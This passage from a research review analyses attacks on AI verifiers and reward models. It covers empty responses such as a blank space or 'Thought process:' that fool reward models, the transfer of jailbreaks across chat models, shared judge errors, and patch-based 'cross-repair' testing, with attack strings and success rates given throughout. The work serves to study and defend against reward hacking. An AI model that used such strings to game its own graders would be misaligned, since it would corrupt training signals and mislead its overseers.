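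The best example here of a change in fine-tuning data is Zhao and colleagues' pair of verifiers, Multi-sub RM and Master-RM-7B. Both have the same base model, but Master-RM-7B's fine-tuning data also includes 20,000 opening sentences labelled NO. Four of the empty responses that Zhao and colleagues tested fooled Multi-sub RM at similar rates on NaturalReasoning, but the added data changed those rates by different amounts.

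| Response | Multi-sub RM | Master-RM-7B | Master-RM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| a blank space | 11.5 | 0.1 | 3.9 |
| ":" | 11.0 | 2.9 | 4.2 |
| "Thought process:" | 10.9 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| "Let's solve this problem step by step." | 8.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The blank space and the longer sentence almost stopped working, while ":" and "Thought process:" still worked about a fifth to a quarter as often as before. Both of these end in a colon, which may or may not be why they still worked. If the difference is real, the four responses succeed for at least partly different reasons, even though they would have been grouped together based on Multi-sub RM's rates alone. Each condition had only one verifier, so a different seed might have produced a different pattern.

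The last column shows a larger verifier, a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family that Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned on the same data. It accepts the blank space more often than the smaller verifier does, but it accepts the longer sentence no more often. The difference between the two attacks therefore depends on something that varies with size. But developers usually pretrain each size separately, so comparing two sizes also compares two pretraining runs. A steady trend across several sizes would be more convincing. The effect of size also differs between model families. On a set of questions from many subjects, the average false-positive rate over ten empty responses was 9.0% for Qwen2.5-7B and 51.4% for Qwen2.5-72B, but 55.0% for Llama 3 8B and 66.2% for Llama 3 70B.

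Changing the prompt gives the cleanest comparison because the verifier's weights stay the same. If deleting the question stops one attack but not another, only the first needs the question. Prompts also matter when combining results from different studies. Qwen2.5-7B accepted "Thought process:" on 20.3% of Zhao and colleagues' NaturalReasoning questions and on 86% of Lyu and colleagues' maths problems. The prompts and the problems both differ, so these numbers do not isolate the prompt's effect, but they show that a model's name alone is not enough to label a column of results.

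### Shared errors from shared pretraining

Llama and Gemma differ in architecture, data and much else. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) isolated the effect of the pretraining seed. They pretrained five copies of T5, an early Google language model, changing only the seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times with different seeds, producing 25 reward models for each task and model size.

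The 25 reward models performed almost equally well on ordinary test data. At three billion parameters, their accuracy at picking the preferred summary averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Differences appeared when the researchers used one reward model to pick the best of several responses and had the others score its choice. Models from the same pretraining run rated the choice higher than models from other runs did, which suggests that they shared some of the error that led the first model to pick it. Two models from different runs disagreed about the best of 16 responses more than half the time, for both summaries and dialogue. The gap persisted from 220 million to three billion parameters, though all these models are tiny by today's standards.

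In a response matrix, five fine-tuning seeds from one pretraining run therefore provide less information than five independent columns. They can still separate two attacks if at least one of the attacks depends on random variation in fine-tuning. If both depend on what the model learned in pretraining, all five columns will tend to agree, and the analyst may mistake this agreement for strong evidence that the attacks belong together. Attacks that separate across pretraining runs but not across fine-tuning seeds probably depend on pretraining in different ways.

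Some failures persisted even when the reward models came from different pretraining runs. Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies against the average score of five reward models, each from a different run. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer stretches of the source. Policies trained for factual accuracy instead wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers. About half of the dialogue answers became lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Policies trained against single members of the ensemble mostly changed in the same ways, so averaging gave little protection.

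### What disagreement leaves out

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out why averaging fails in such cases. In the simplest version of their model, each judge's score is the response's true quality plus a shared error *c* and a private error *u*. Both errors vary from response to response, and the private errors are independent of each other and of *c*. For *J* judges with equally variable private errors, the variance of the average score's error and the expected disagreement between judges are

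Var(average error) = Var(*c*) + Var(*u*)/*J*

Expected disagreement = ((*J* − 1)/*J*) Var(*u*)

Here disagreement means the average squared distance between each judge's score and the panel's mean. If five judges have private errors with a variance of 1 and no shared error, the error of their average has a variance of 0.2 and their disagreement is 0.8. Adding a shared error with a variance of 1 makes the panel much less reliable, raising the variance of the average's error to 1.2, but leaves the disagreement at 0.8.

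Adding more judges of the same kind would not reveal an error they all share, and neither would analyzing their scores more closely. Suppose every judge gives long answers two undeserved points. The scores would be the same if long answers really were two points better. Afrin and Shihab prove that, without extra assumptions, nobody can identify a shared error from the judges' scores alone, because adding any amount to the true quality and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves the scores unchanged.

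The analyst therefore needs outside information about the score each response deserved. As with success labels, this information is hardest to get when an attack alters a real answer, and any estimate of that answer's quality will contain errors. Afrin and Shihab show that independent noise in the estimate looks exactly like an error shared by all the judges, so part of an apparent shared weakness may come from the estimate itself.

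Their experiments with real judges are small. In one, a panel of four was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent judges. In another, on grade-school arithmetic, panels of five chose a correct response slightly more often than single judges (by 2.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8). The model that wrote the responses was right only 3% of the time, so this result may not hold for stronger models.

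### Why pairwise correlations cannot show joint failure

A developer who plans to use several verifiers together wants to know how often an attack fools all of them on the same problem. With three or more verifiers, the correlations between pairs do not determine how often this happens. The table shows three invented cases in which three verifiers judge the same attack on eight problems. Each cell gives the number of problems.

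| Case | All three accept | Exactly two accept | Exactly one accepts | None accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 2 |

Suppose each case is symmetric across the three verifiers, so that in case 2, for example, each is the only one to accept on two problems. Then in every case, each verifier accepts the attack on four of the eight problems and each pair accepts it together on two, so all the pairwise correlations are zero. But all three verifiers accept it together on one problem in case 1, two in case 2 and none in case 3. If the developer required all three to accept, the attack would succeed 25% of the time in case 2 and never in case 3.

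*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) applies this standard result from probability theory to groups of language models and measures how much it matters in practice. The 67 models in the main experiment answered questions rather than verifying answers. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to how often each pair of models failed together predicted 2.3%. The true rate is uncertain because there were only 17 such problems, but its 95% interval of 3.0% to 8.1% lies above the prediction.

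Chen attributes the excess to problems that every model fails. If 5% of problems are like this and each model fails independently on 20% of the rest, the rate at which all *m* models fail is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2ᵐ. That is 5.8% for three models, and it never drops below 5% however many models are added. The usual pairwise model predicts a rate that keeps falling towards zero. The measured gap also grew with the number of models, as this explanation implies. However, errors in the answer key would produce the same pattern, because every model that solved those problems correctly would be marked wrong. Noise in the measure of quality causes the same difficulty.

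The result also depends on the type of question. For each of 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one of the models tested answered correctly, perhaps because some model usually guesses correctly. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 such questions, there were ten that no model answered correctly.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which makes the panel of nine worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The errors were therefore not independent, but a comparison with independent errors cannot show that joint failures were more common than the pairwise correlations imply. The figure of 2.2 cannot show this either, because it is calculated from the average pairwise correlation,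 and panels with the same average could have quite different rates of joint failure.

The solution is to count joint failures directly, which requires keeping each verifier's verdict on every problem. A response profile made of average rates is not enough, because two verifiers that each accept an attack half the time would have identical entries in the matrix whether they accept it on the same problems or on completely different ones.

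### Attacks that no variant separates

Variants of a verifier can separate two attacks only if at least one variant differs in something that affects the attacks differently. In Eisenstein and colleagues' work, summaries became longer and copied more from the source. The reward models might have separate weaknesses for length and copying, or they might reward only length, since a longer summary has room for longer copied passages. Changing the pretraining seed does not settle this, because every run trained on the same human preferences. Training a reward model on comparisons between summaries of equal length might settle it, because a preference for copying that did not depend on length would remain.

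A verifier that rejects nearly everything has a similar problem. In the seven-judge audit, Qwen3.6 clearly separates "{" from the other 13 attacks, but it accepts each of those 13 on at most 3.2% of problems, so its results give little evidence about whether they belong together. An analyst who used only this judge would group the 13 together just because they rarely work on Qwen3.6.

If a group is a set of attacks that no tested variant separates, adding a variant can split a group but never merge two, so the number of groups found is a minimum for that set of attacks, provided that the separations are larger than chance. The count means little without a list of what the variants changed. Finding that attacks stay together across five fine-tuning seeds is much weaker evidence than finding that they stay together when the base model, training data and prompt change, although a report could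 describe both results as one group found across several verifiers.

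## What it means when attacks transfer together

An attack found on one model transfers if it also works on another. Its transfer profile is the set of independently built models it transfers to. This is a simplified response profile in which each cell records only whether the attack worked, and each column is an independently built model instead of a planned variant.

Attacks of similar strength that use the same weakness should transfer to the same models, but unrelated attacks can do so too. So if two attacks fool the same four verifiers from four companies and fail on the same three others, this does not prove that both attacks use a weakness that the four share and the others lack.

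A match between two attacks' profiles is stronger evidence that the attacks are related when unrelated attacks would rarely match. If two unrelated attacks each fool three of six verifiers, and every set of three is equally likely, their profiles match one time in 20. If both attacks are strong enough to fool five of the six, their profiles match one time in six. If the six verifiers are two families of three, and verifiers in the same family always respond alike, an attack that fools exactly three must fool one whole family, so the profiles of two unrelated attacks that each fool three match half the time.

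### Strength and similarity predict transfer

Angell, Brinkmann and He (*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, 2025) measured both effects for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chat model to answer a request it should refuse. They applied 33 jailbreak methods, including role-play, persuasion and ciphers, to 313 harmful requests. They ran each of the resulting 10,329 prompts ten times on each of 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. A language-model judge scored each response from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful with the harmful request).

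A prompt's strength on a model is the average of its ten scores, and its success is the highest of the ten. Angell and colleagues counted a prompt as working on the target if its success exceeded 0.5. For nearly one prompt in five, the highest and lowest of the ten scores were a full point apart, so a study that samples one response per prompt will record many transfers, and many failures to transfer, by luck.

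The measure of similarity between two models uses 10,000 harmless instructions, which keeps refusals from affecting it. Each model computes a vector at the end of each instruction, 80% of the way through its layers. An instruction's neighbours in that model are the 100 other instructions with the closest vectors. The similarity of the two models is the number of neighbour pairs found in both models, divided by the number found in either. This works even if the two models' vectors have different lengths.

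They then used AUROC to measure how well a prompt's strength on one model (the source) predicts its success on another (the target). AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen prompt that worked on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen prompt that failed, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For each pair of models, they averaged the scores from both directions.

An attack's strength on the source model generally predicted transfer better when the two models were more similar. No highly similar pair had weak transfer, although some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer. The relationship was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six of the 20 models are that large, and three of those are 70-billion-parameter Llama models. Angell and colleagues chose the 80% layer because it predicted transfer best, which probably makes the relationship look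 somewhat stronger than it is.

### Making two models more alike

Similar models may also have had similar safety training, so this correlation does not show that similarity causes transfer. Angell and colleagues therefore made three pairs of models from different families more similar through distillation, which trains a student model to imitate a teacher's responses. They trained each student on its teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, but on none of the teacher's responses to harmful requests. They also trained it on 5,120 examples of its own refusals so that it would keep refusing harmful requests.

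Distilling Gemma 2 27B into Qwen2.5 14B raised their similarity from 0.28 to 0.42, and similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two pairs. In all three pairs, the prompts that were strong on the student became more successful on the teacher, for any cut-off for a strong prompt from 0.5 to 0.9. New attacks optimised on the distilled student also transferred to the teacher better than attacks optimised on the original student.

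Neither the prompts nor the teacher changed in the test with existing prompts, so the average success on the teacher could rise only because a different set of prompts now counted as strong on the student. Training only on the teacher's harmless answers had therefore made the student a better guide to what fools the teacher. Many developers train models on the output of other models, so separately named models in a response matrix may provide less independent evidence than they appear to.

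The experiment is less conclusive about whether similarity was the cause. Transfer did not rise in step with similarity during training, which Angell and colleagues attribute to measuring similarity at only one layer. They also measured similarity on instructions from the distillation dataset, so some of the measured gain may be specific to those instructions. They tried only three pairs, with one training setting.

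The version published at ICLR 2026, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, adds that jailbreaks based on personas transfer far more often than those based on ciphers. It argues that this is because attacks in ordinary language exploit something models share, while ciphers depend on the quirks of individual models. Some of the difference may be due to ability, since a small model that can't decode a cipher can't follow a request written in it.

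These studies compared models and did not try to group attacks, but their results make matching profiles weaker evidence that two attacks exploit the same weakness. Two persona attacks might transfer to the same 15 of the 20 models because both are strong and many of the models are alike, even if the attacks exploit different weaknesses. Correcting for attack strength solves only part of this problem, because seven of the 20 are related Llama models and their results are not independent.

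### Strong attacks that do not transfer

An attack's strength against one model does not by itself determine whether it transfers to others. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) compares attacks that change a model's input with attacks that change the values it computes internally. On image classifiers, the internal attacks were as successful as well-known input attacks against the model they were made for, but they failed to transfer. Internal attacks also jailbroke language models, and those jailbreaks did not transfer either. A later version, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, proposes that input attacks transfer readily because models share an input space, while internal attacks transfer only if the models' internal geometries correlate.

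Attacks on verifiers are usually text, so this theory suggests that they should transfer readily. Yet Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, found text attacks on reward models that mostly did not transfer. Their method, Adv-RM, uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write poor responses that a target reward model scores highly. In tests on three leading reward models, human annotators confirmed that the target had scored the worse of two responses higher in 100% of attacks on Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, 83% on Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward and 79% on Nemotron-4-340B-Reward.

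The attacks exposed a different weakness in each model. Skywork gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, the 70B Nemotron model to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the 340B Nemotron model to responses without punctuation. There was some weak transfer involving Skywork, but no attacks transferred between the two Nemotron models.

The search itself discouraged transfer, so these results don't show that reward models rarely share weaknesses. It rewarded a response for a high score from the target and a low score from a second reward model, and gave the second score eight to twelve times as much weight. Bukharin and colleagues had a good reason for this, since a response that several reward models score highly may really be good. But when the target was Skywork or the 340B model, the second model was the 70B Nemotron, so attacks found on those two targets were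 selected to fail on the 70B model.

The lack of transfer in the other direction, from the 70B model to the 340B model, is better evidence that the two have separate weaknesses. The second model in that search was an in-house NVIDIA reward model. However, NVIDIA also built both Nemotron models, so the in-house model may have resembled the 340B model enough to make transfer to the 340B model less likely too.

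A simulated experiment shows how easily such a search finds attacks that do not transfer. Bukharin and colleagues trained two reward models on the same examples, changing only the random seed that set their order. The search still found poor responses that one model scored above average and the other scored low. A failure to transfer found this way is therefore weak evidence about whether two models broadly share their weaknesses.

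An optimised attack works on the model it was optimised against, so three attacks found on three different models will have different profiles if none of them transfers. Repetition, gibberish and missing punctuation might be separate weaknesses, or they might all come from a general failure to penalise strange text, with that failure taking a different form in each model. An analyst should therefore leave the source model out of an attack's profile, or compare only attacks found on the same source model.

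### A shared defence can look like a shared weakness

Independently built models can also become alike because their developers defend them in the same way. The best evidence comes from image classifiers defended by adversarial training, which is training on attacked pictures.

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, built attacks on four small classifiers and tested them on eight larger ones, using both a hardened and a standard version of each. The table gives the target classifiers' average percentage accuracy on 2,000 attacked images. Lower accuracy means stronger transfer.

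| Attack built on | Hardened targets | Standard targets |
|---|---|---|
| Hardened classifiers | 13.16 | 26.58 |
| Standard classifiers | 48.09 | 32.88 |

Attacks built on hardened classifiers outperformed those built on standard classifiers by 35 points against hardened targets but only 6 points against standard ones (1.8 and 0.3 in log-odds). If these attacks were simply stronger, their advantage should be similar against both kinds of target. The difference suggests that hardened classifiers share something that standard classifiers mostly lack.

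Comparisons across a row are less reliable because the two kinds of target start from different accuracies. Hardening lowers accuracy on unaltered images. A hardened DenseNet201, for example, classified only 65% of them correctly, so some of the errors in the hardened column would have happened without any attack.

Awad and colleagues suggest that hardened classifiers rely on the main parts of an object, such as an ostrich's head and legs, while standard ones rely more on fine details, such as the texture of its feathers. If so, an attack that disrupts the main parts would work on many hardened classifiers. This hypothesis is reasonable but still needs a direct test, because the evidence for it is a set of maps showing which pixels influenced a few example classifications.

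In Awad and colleagues' benchmark, as is common in such experiments, the attacks could change each pixel by up to 16 of 255 brightness levels. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, object to changes this large, which can damage a picture so much that many classifiers fail on it without sharing any particular weakness. The percentages in the table are therefore hard to interpret, although general damage would not easily explain why the advantage was so much larger against hardened targets.

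In their main test, Wang, Zheng and colleagues therefore limited the change to four brightness levels and used only images that every system had classified correctly before the attack. They also divided a transferred attack's success rate on each target by the success rate of an attack built directly on that target. If a transferred attack works 10% of the time and a direct attack only 20%, the ratio is 0.5, and the low transfer rate partly reflects how hard the target is to attack by any method.

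Under these stricter conditions, attacks still transferred between hardened classifiers with different architectures, but transferred only weakly between two classifiers with the same architecture if just one was hardened. Wang, Zheng and colleagues also mapped where each system was sensitive to attack, and found that systems with the same type of defence had similar maps.

A similar pattern appeared for purifiers, which are meant to clean an image before a classifier sees it. Attacks built on one purifier succeeded against others 80.4% of the time on average, even with the limit of four levels. All the purifiers fed the same classifier, which could have caused some of this transfer. But attacks built on weak purifiers transferred poorly to stronger ones, so the shared classifier can't be the whole explanation.

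The same thing could happen with verifiers, although text models may behave differently from image classifiers. Suppose two attacks fool three verifiers trained on the same adversarial examples but fail on three verifiers without that training. The matching profiles may show only that the training doesn't stop either attack, or even makes the verifiers more vulnerable to both, perhaps for different reasons. Every attack that the training does stop will fail on the same three verifiers, so these attacks may look like a single group. A matrix with both of Zhao and colleagues' Master-RM verifiers, for example, would count the effect of their shared adversarial examples twice.

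### Grouping models instead of attacks

An analyst can also group models instead of attacks by clustering the columns of a response matrix. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) grouped 82 models from 24 providers by how they responded to the same prompts. They turned the responses into vectors with a text-embedding model and placed models with similar responses close together on a map.

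For the 79 models with complete data, a model's position on the map helped predict how often jailbreaks would succeed on it. With only five test prompts per model, an item response model predicted this success rate with an average error of 12.5 percentage points. Combining it with the map and the raw success rate from those prompts reduced the error to 10.8 points.

Helm and colleagues also tested whether a defence chosen for one model would help a similar one. Each defence was an example of a refused request, placed before the user's prompt. They picked the best of 220 examples for each of 23 models and tried these choices on other models. Thirty of those other models shared a provider with at least one of the 23. For these, the nearest model's defence reduced the attack success rate by 32.7 points, measured by keyword matching, compared with 28.6 for a defence chosen for a model from the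 same provider. With a language-model judge, the reductions were 22.1 and 21.2 points, so the advantage fell from 4.1 points to 0.9.

The defences largely made models refuse more requests of every kind. Under keyword matching, compliance with harmless requests fell from 73% to 41% when each model used its best defence. On attacks that Helm and colleagues had not used to choose the defence, this loss roughly cancelled out the reduction in harmful answers.

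Maps made from harmless prompts predicted attack success about as well as those made from a typical category of harmful prompts. Helm and colleagues conclude that the map reflects "a general behavioral posture rather than category-specific vulnerability". If so, two neighbouring models are probably about equally vulnerable overall, but their closeness on the map doesn't show which attacks exploit the same weakness.

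Verifiers can form clear groups even when the attacks form no meaningful ones. If half the verifiers are lenient and half are strict, and the attacks range from weak to strong, the verifiers form two groups while the attacks differ only in strength. Attacks can also be easy to tell apart when the verifiers form no clear groups. This can happen if two attacks use separate weaknesses that vary independently across verifiers.

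Model groups are still useful for choosing which columns to include. Helm and colleagues' clustering suggested three groups among the 82 models. On the 15 targets where they could compare every option, defences chosen for three representative models achieved 93% of the reduction available from all 23 under keyword matching and 99% under the language-model judge. If verifiers are similarly redundant, adding dozens more from the same few groups would improve a grouping of attacks much less than one might expect from the number of columns.

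A verifier's group, like its column in the matrix, depends on its prompt. Helm and colleagues ran one small model, Gemma 3 4B, with 100 different system prompts, and its attack success rate ranged from 22% to 80%.

### Controls for a transfer-based grouping

Grouping attacks by how they transfer requires comparing attacks of similar strength. The analyst can measure each attack's average success over repeated samples, excluding its source model, and then check whether attacks in the proposed group have results more similar to each other's than to those of equally strong, unrelated attacks. Attacks of moderate strength are the most useful for this comparison, because attacks that fool nearly every verifier, or hardly any, will have similar results whatever their causes.

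It also needs dissimilar verifiers. Choosing verifiers from different developers does not ensure this, since distillation can make models from different families more alike. A better method is to measure similarity on ordinary inputs, as Angell and colleagues did, and choose verifiers with low similarity. Where that is impossible, the analyst can count a family of similar verifiers as one. In the example with two families of three verifiers each, this reduces six apparent agreements to two.

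Finally, the verifiers should have different defences, and these should vary independently of the base model. One design prepares two base models, X and Y, in three ways each: unhardened, hardened with method 1 and hardened with method 2. If two attacks fool both verifiers hardened with method 1 and no others, the shared defence may explain the match. If they fool all three versions of X and no version of Y, the base model may explain it. But if both attacks fool unhardened X, X with method 2 and Y with method 1, and fail on the other three, neither the base model nor the defence can explain the pattern on its own, so a shared weakness becomes more plausible.

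Even then, six verifiers are too few for a large collection of attacks, because unrelated attacks can fool exactly the same verifiers by chance. Thirty unrelated attacks form 435 pairs. If each attack fools three of the six verifiers and every set of three is equally likely, about 22 pairs will fool the same three by chance. With twelve sufficiently different verifiers and attacks that each fool six, there are 924 possible sets of six, and the expected number of chance matches falls to about 0.5.

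## Patching one attack and testing the others

Two attacks can fool the same verifiers for unrelated reasons, and testing more verifiers makes such coincidences rarer but doesn't rule them out. A more direct check is to patch a verifier against one attack and see whether the other still works, much as software developers treat crashes that disappear after one fix as a single bug. If a patch that targets only one attack also stops the other, the two probably depend on something in common. Making sure that a patch targets only one attack is difficult.

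### Measuring cross-repair

Cross-repair from attack *a* to attack *b* is the relative fall in *b*'s success after a patch against *a*:

*C*(*a* → *b*) = 1 − (*b*'s success rate after the patch against *a*) / (*b*'s success rate before it)

If *b* succeeded 40% of the time before the patch and 10% afterwards, the cross-repair is 75%. A value of 100% means that the patch stopped *b* completely, zero means that it made no difference to *b*, and a negative value means that *b* now works better than before. Negative values have no lower limit. Zhao and colleagues tested whether step-by-step reasoning and a majority vote over five attempts would make Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct harder to fool. On GSM8K, its false-positive rate for a blank space rose from 14.4% to 91.3%, a cross-repair of −534%.

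The full matrix has a row for each patch and a column for each attack. For 14 attacks, the analyst makes 14 copies of a verifier, patches each copy against a different attack, and runs all 14 attacks on every copy and on the original, which gives 210 success rates. The diagonal shows how much each patch lowers the success rate of the attack it targets. If that drop is near zero, the patch has failed, and the rest of its row is uninformative.

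The patched copies are variants of the verifier, so each column is an attack's response profile, and the analyst can cluster the columns like any other profiles. Each entry is also evidence about a particular pair of attacks, the one patched and the one tested. A profile across unrelated verifiers cannot provide this evidence.

### Why cross-repair does not sort attacks neatly

Cross-repair does not have to be symmetric or transitive, but people usually treat "shares a mechanism" as both. If *a* shares a mechanism with *b*, then *b* shares it with *a*, and if *b* shares it with *c*, so does *a*. Attacks related in this way fall into separate groups with no overlaps.

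Suppose a judge overrates both long answers and confident ones. Attack *a* pads a wrong answer and makes it sound confident, and either change alone fools the judge. Attack *b* only pads the answer. A patch that stops *a* has to remove both weaknesses, so it also stops *b*. A patch that stops *b* only has to remove the preference for length, so *a* still works because of its confident tone. Cross-repair is therefore 100% from *a* to *b* and 0% from *b* to *a*.

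Cross-repair is not always transitive. Suppose a judge overrates length and trusts citations without checking them. Attack *a* needs only the first flaw, attack *c* needs only the second, and attack *b* needs both. Correcting the preference for length stops *a* and *b*, while making the judge check citations stops *b* and *c*. If a developer uses the first patch against *a* and the second against *b*, the patch against *a* also stops *b*, and the patch against *b* also stops *c*, but the patch against *a* does not stop *c*. The developer could also stop *b* by correcting the preference for length, which would stop *a* but not *c*, so cross-repair depends on the choice of patch as well as on the attacks.

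An analyst who still wants groups can measure the similarity between two attacks by the smaller of the scores in the two directions, so that a pair counts as close only if each patch stops the other attack. This discards the asymmetry, so it is better to publish the full matrix too. Merging groups transitively, as the DeClaW system did with image attacks, is also risky because *a* and *c* would be grouped together if both were close to *b*, even if they weren't close to each other.

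### An early matrix for image classifiers

Researchers built matrices like this for image classifiers several years before they built them for text. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) used five types of attack on ResNet-50, a standard network, which sorted photographs into 100 classes. Three types change pixel values directly: L∞ limits the largest change to any value, L2 limits the overall distance from the original, and L1 limits the sum of the changes. The JPEG type changes the representation that JPEG compression uses, and the elastic type warps the picture. Each type came in six or seven sizes, making 32 attacks in total. Kang and colleagues trained classifiers against each type at a range of sizes and then ran every attack on them.

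Training classifiers against large elastic warps generally made them more resistant to those warps but less resistant to all the other attacks, so cross-repair was negative. Compared with training against L∞ attacks, training against L2 attacks gave slightly less protection from L∞ attacks but more from all the other types. A developer who expects several kinds of attack might therefore do better to train against L2, even if L∞ attacks are the main concern.

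Kang and colleagues also showed that the choice of attack sizes can easily mislead. When they deliberately kept a biased selection of sizes, the L1 and elastic attacks looked stronger than they did in the full results. They therefore drew only conclusions that did not depend on how the sizes of one attack type compare with those of another. The elastic result is one of these, because training against large warps improved resistance to warps and lowered resistance to everything else, whatever the scale.

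### Cross-repair in models that score text

The closest equivalent for text comes from *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, by Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin. They studied reward models and two kinds of search model, retrievers and rerankers. A retriever turns the query and each passage into vectors and ranks the passages by their similarity to the query. A reranker then reads the query together with each of the retriever's top passages to improve their order. Neither is a verifier, but including them shows how much the results depend on the model.

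Three of the attacks edit a bad text until the model ranks it above better text. Rudimentary edits insert, delete or swap characters and words at random. HotFlip swaps replace tokens using the model's gradients. Masked-model swaps use a second language model to find replacements that fit the context. For reward models, the attack starts from a response that people rejected and succeeds if the edited version outscores the response they preferred. For search models, it starts from an irrelevant passage and succeeds if that passage ranks first. Each attack can use up to 512 edits and starts over for each trained model. This re-optimization makes the attacks harder to stop than a fixed list of old ones.

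The other two attacks insert text. Sentence injection adds an unrelated sentence to a good response or passage and succeeds if the score rises at all. Query injection, which applies only to search models, adds the query to an irrelevant passage and succeeds if the passage ranks first. Because the attacks define success differently, their success rates are not directly comparable.

Tamber and colleagues compared five training methods. Rudimentary and HotFlip training penalise the model when an edited text outscores the original, and injection training mostly works the same way. PGD training shifts the token vectors in the direction that most increases the model's error, and teaches the model to score correctly anyway. Paraphrase training teaches the model to score a text and its paraphrase similarly. A combined method uses all of these except paraphrasing. The table gives cross-repair in per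 cent for the reward models, calculated from the success rates after medium-strength training.

| Training | Rudimentary edits | HotFlip swaps | Masked-model swaps | Sentence injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rudimentary | 28 | 8 | 3 | 23 |
| HotFlip | 21 | 28 | 2 | 12 |
| PGD | 5 | 3 | 1 | 15 |
| Injection | 9 | 3 | 2 | 99 |
| Paraphrase | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Combined | 33 | 32 | 2 | 99 |
| *Success before training* | *93.3* | *95.3* | *99.3* | *2.3* |

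The table has no attack that matches PGD or paraphrase training, and no model trained on masked-model swaps. We can therefore compare both directions only for pairs drawn from rudimentary edits, HotFlip swaps and sentence injection.

HotFlip training cut the success of rudimentary edits from 93.3% to 73.7%, a cross-repair of 21%, but rudimentary training cut the success of HotFlip swaps only from 95.3% to 88.0%, a cross-repair of 8%. Each method reduced the success of its own attack by 28%, so the difference isn't due to the HotFlip patch being stronger overall. The same asymmetry appeared at all three training strengths.

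| Strength | HotFlip training, effect on HotFlip swaps | HotFlip training, effect on rudimentary edits | Rudimentary training, effect on rudimentary edits | Rudimentary training, effect on HotFlip swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Medium | 28 | 21 | 28 | 8 |
| Strong | 56 | 68 | 68 | 27 |

At the strong setting, HotFlip training was as effective against rudimentary edits as rudimentary training was. A likely explanation is that HotFlip searches for the most damaging replacement tokens, so a model that resists those also resists most random damage, while a model trained only on random damage may never have seen the worst replacements. If so, a developer who could use only one of the two patches should choose HotFlip training. The figures come from 300 rejected responses to 100 prompts, and only one trained model is reported for each setting, so the exact percentages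 could change with another random seed.

Tamber and colleagues mainly summarise transfer as a rank correlation between training strength and robustness. The correlation is 0.91 for training on HotFlip and testing on rudimentary edits, and 0.86 for the reverse. This hides most of the asymmetry, because a rank correlation measures how consistently robustness rises with training strength, not how much it rises. It is therefore a poor substitute for the matrix.

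The sentence-injection column shows that the cross-repair formula can make small changes look large when an attack rarely succeeds. Rudimentary training appears to repair sentence injection by 23%, more than HotFlip training repairs rudimentary edits, but the attack's success rate fell only from 2.33% to 1.79%. With PGD training, sentence injection succeeded 3.97% of the time at the weak setting, 1.99% at the medium setting and 4.01% at the strong setting, which gives cross-repairs of −70%, 15% and −72%. Training strength is unlikely to have such an erratic effect, so most of this is probably variation between training runs. An analyst should leave out attacks that rarely worked before the repair.

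The combined method gave the best overall protection. Tamber and colleagues also trained chat models using the combined reward models and an unpatched one, and a language-model judge compared the results. The chat models trained with the medium-strength combined reward models won about 46% of comparisons, lost 40% to 43%, and tied the rest. They also drifted less from the original chat model. This is modest evidence that the patches removed weaknesses that a chat model would otherwise exploit during training, but it doesn't show which of the four patches mattered.

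### When the success rate cannot fall

Success rates also hide differences between the retrievers. HotFlip swaps succeeded 100% of the time against the unpatched retriever and after every training method at every strength, so every cross-repair to HotFlip is zero, even for HotFlip training itself. But the average number of edits the attack needed did change.

| Retriever | HotFlip success (%) | Edits needed |
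|---|---|---|
| Unpatched | 100 | 16.2 |
| Medium HotFlip training | 100 | 18.4 |
| Medium rudimentary training | 100 | 20.3 |
| Strong rudimentary training | 100 | 24.3 |
| Combined training | 100 | 24.2 |

Strong rudimentary training raised the number of edits needed by half, so a patch for one attack also made a different attack harder. When an attack nearly always succeeds, the number of edits is therefore a better measure than the success rate, and the analyst can divide the number after the patch by the number before it. Tamber and colleagues count a failed attack as 512 edits, so this ratio understates the effect of patches that stop many attacks completely.

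The measured effect of a patch also depends on the size of the attacker's search. Against the unpatched retriever, a small search for rudimentary edits succeeded 72.2% of the time, and strong rudimentary training cut this to 9.3%. A search with more steps and more candidates at each step succeeded 99.7% of the time before the same training and 78.0% afterwards. The patch therefore appears to reduce the success rate of the attack it targets by 87% or by 22%, depending on the search. Two cross-repair figures are comparable only if the searches were equally thorough.

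### The same patch on different models

Whether a patch against one attack helps against another also depends on the model. The table shows the number of edits needed after medium-strength training, divided by the number needed before it. A value above 1 means the attack became harder.

| Model | HotFlip training, rudimentary edits | Rudimentary training, HotFlip swaps | Injection training, rudimentary edits |
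|---|---|---|---|
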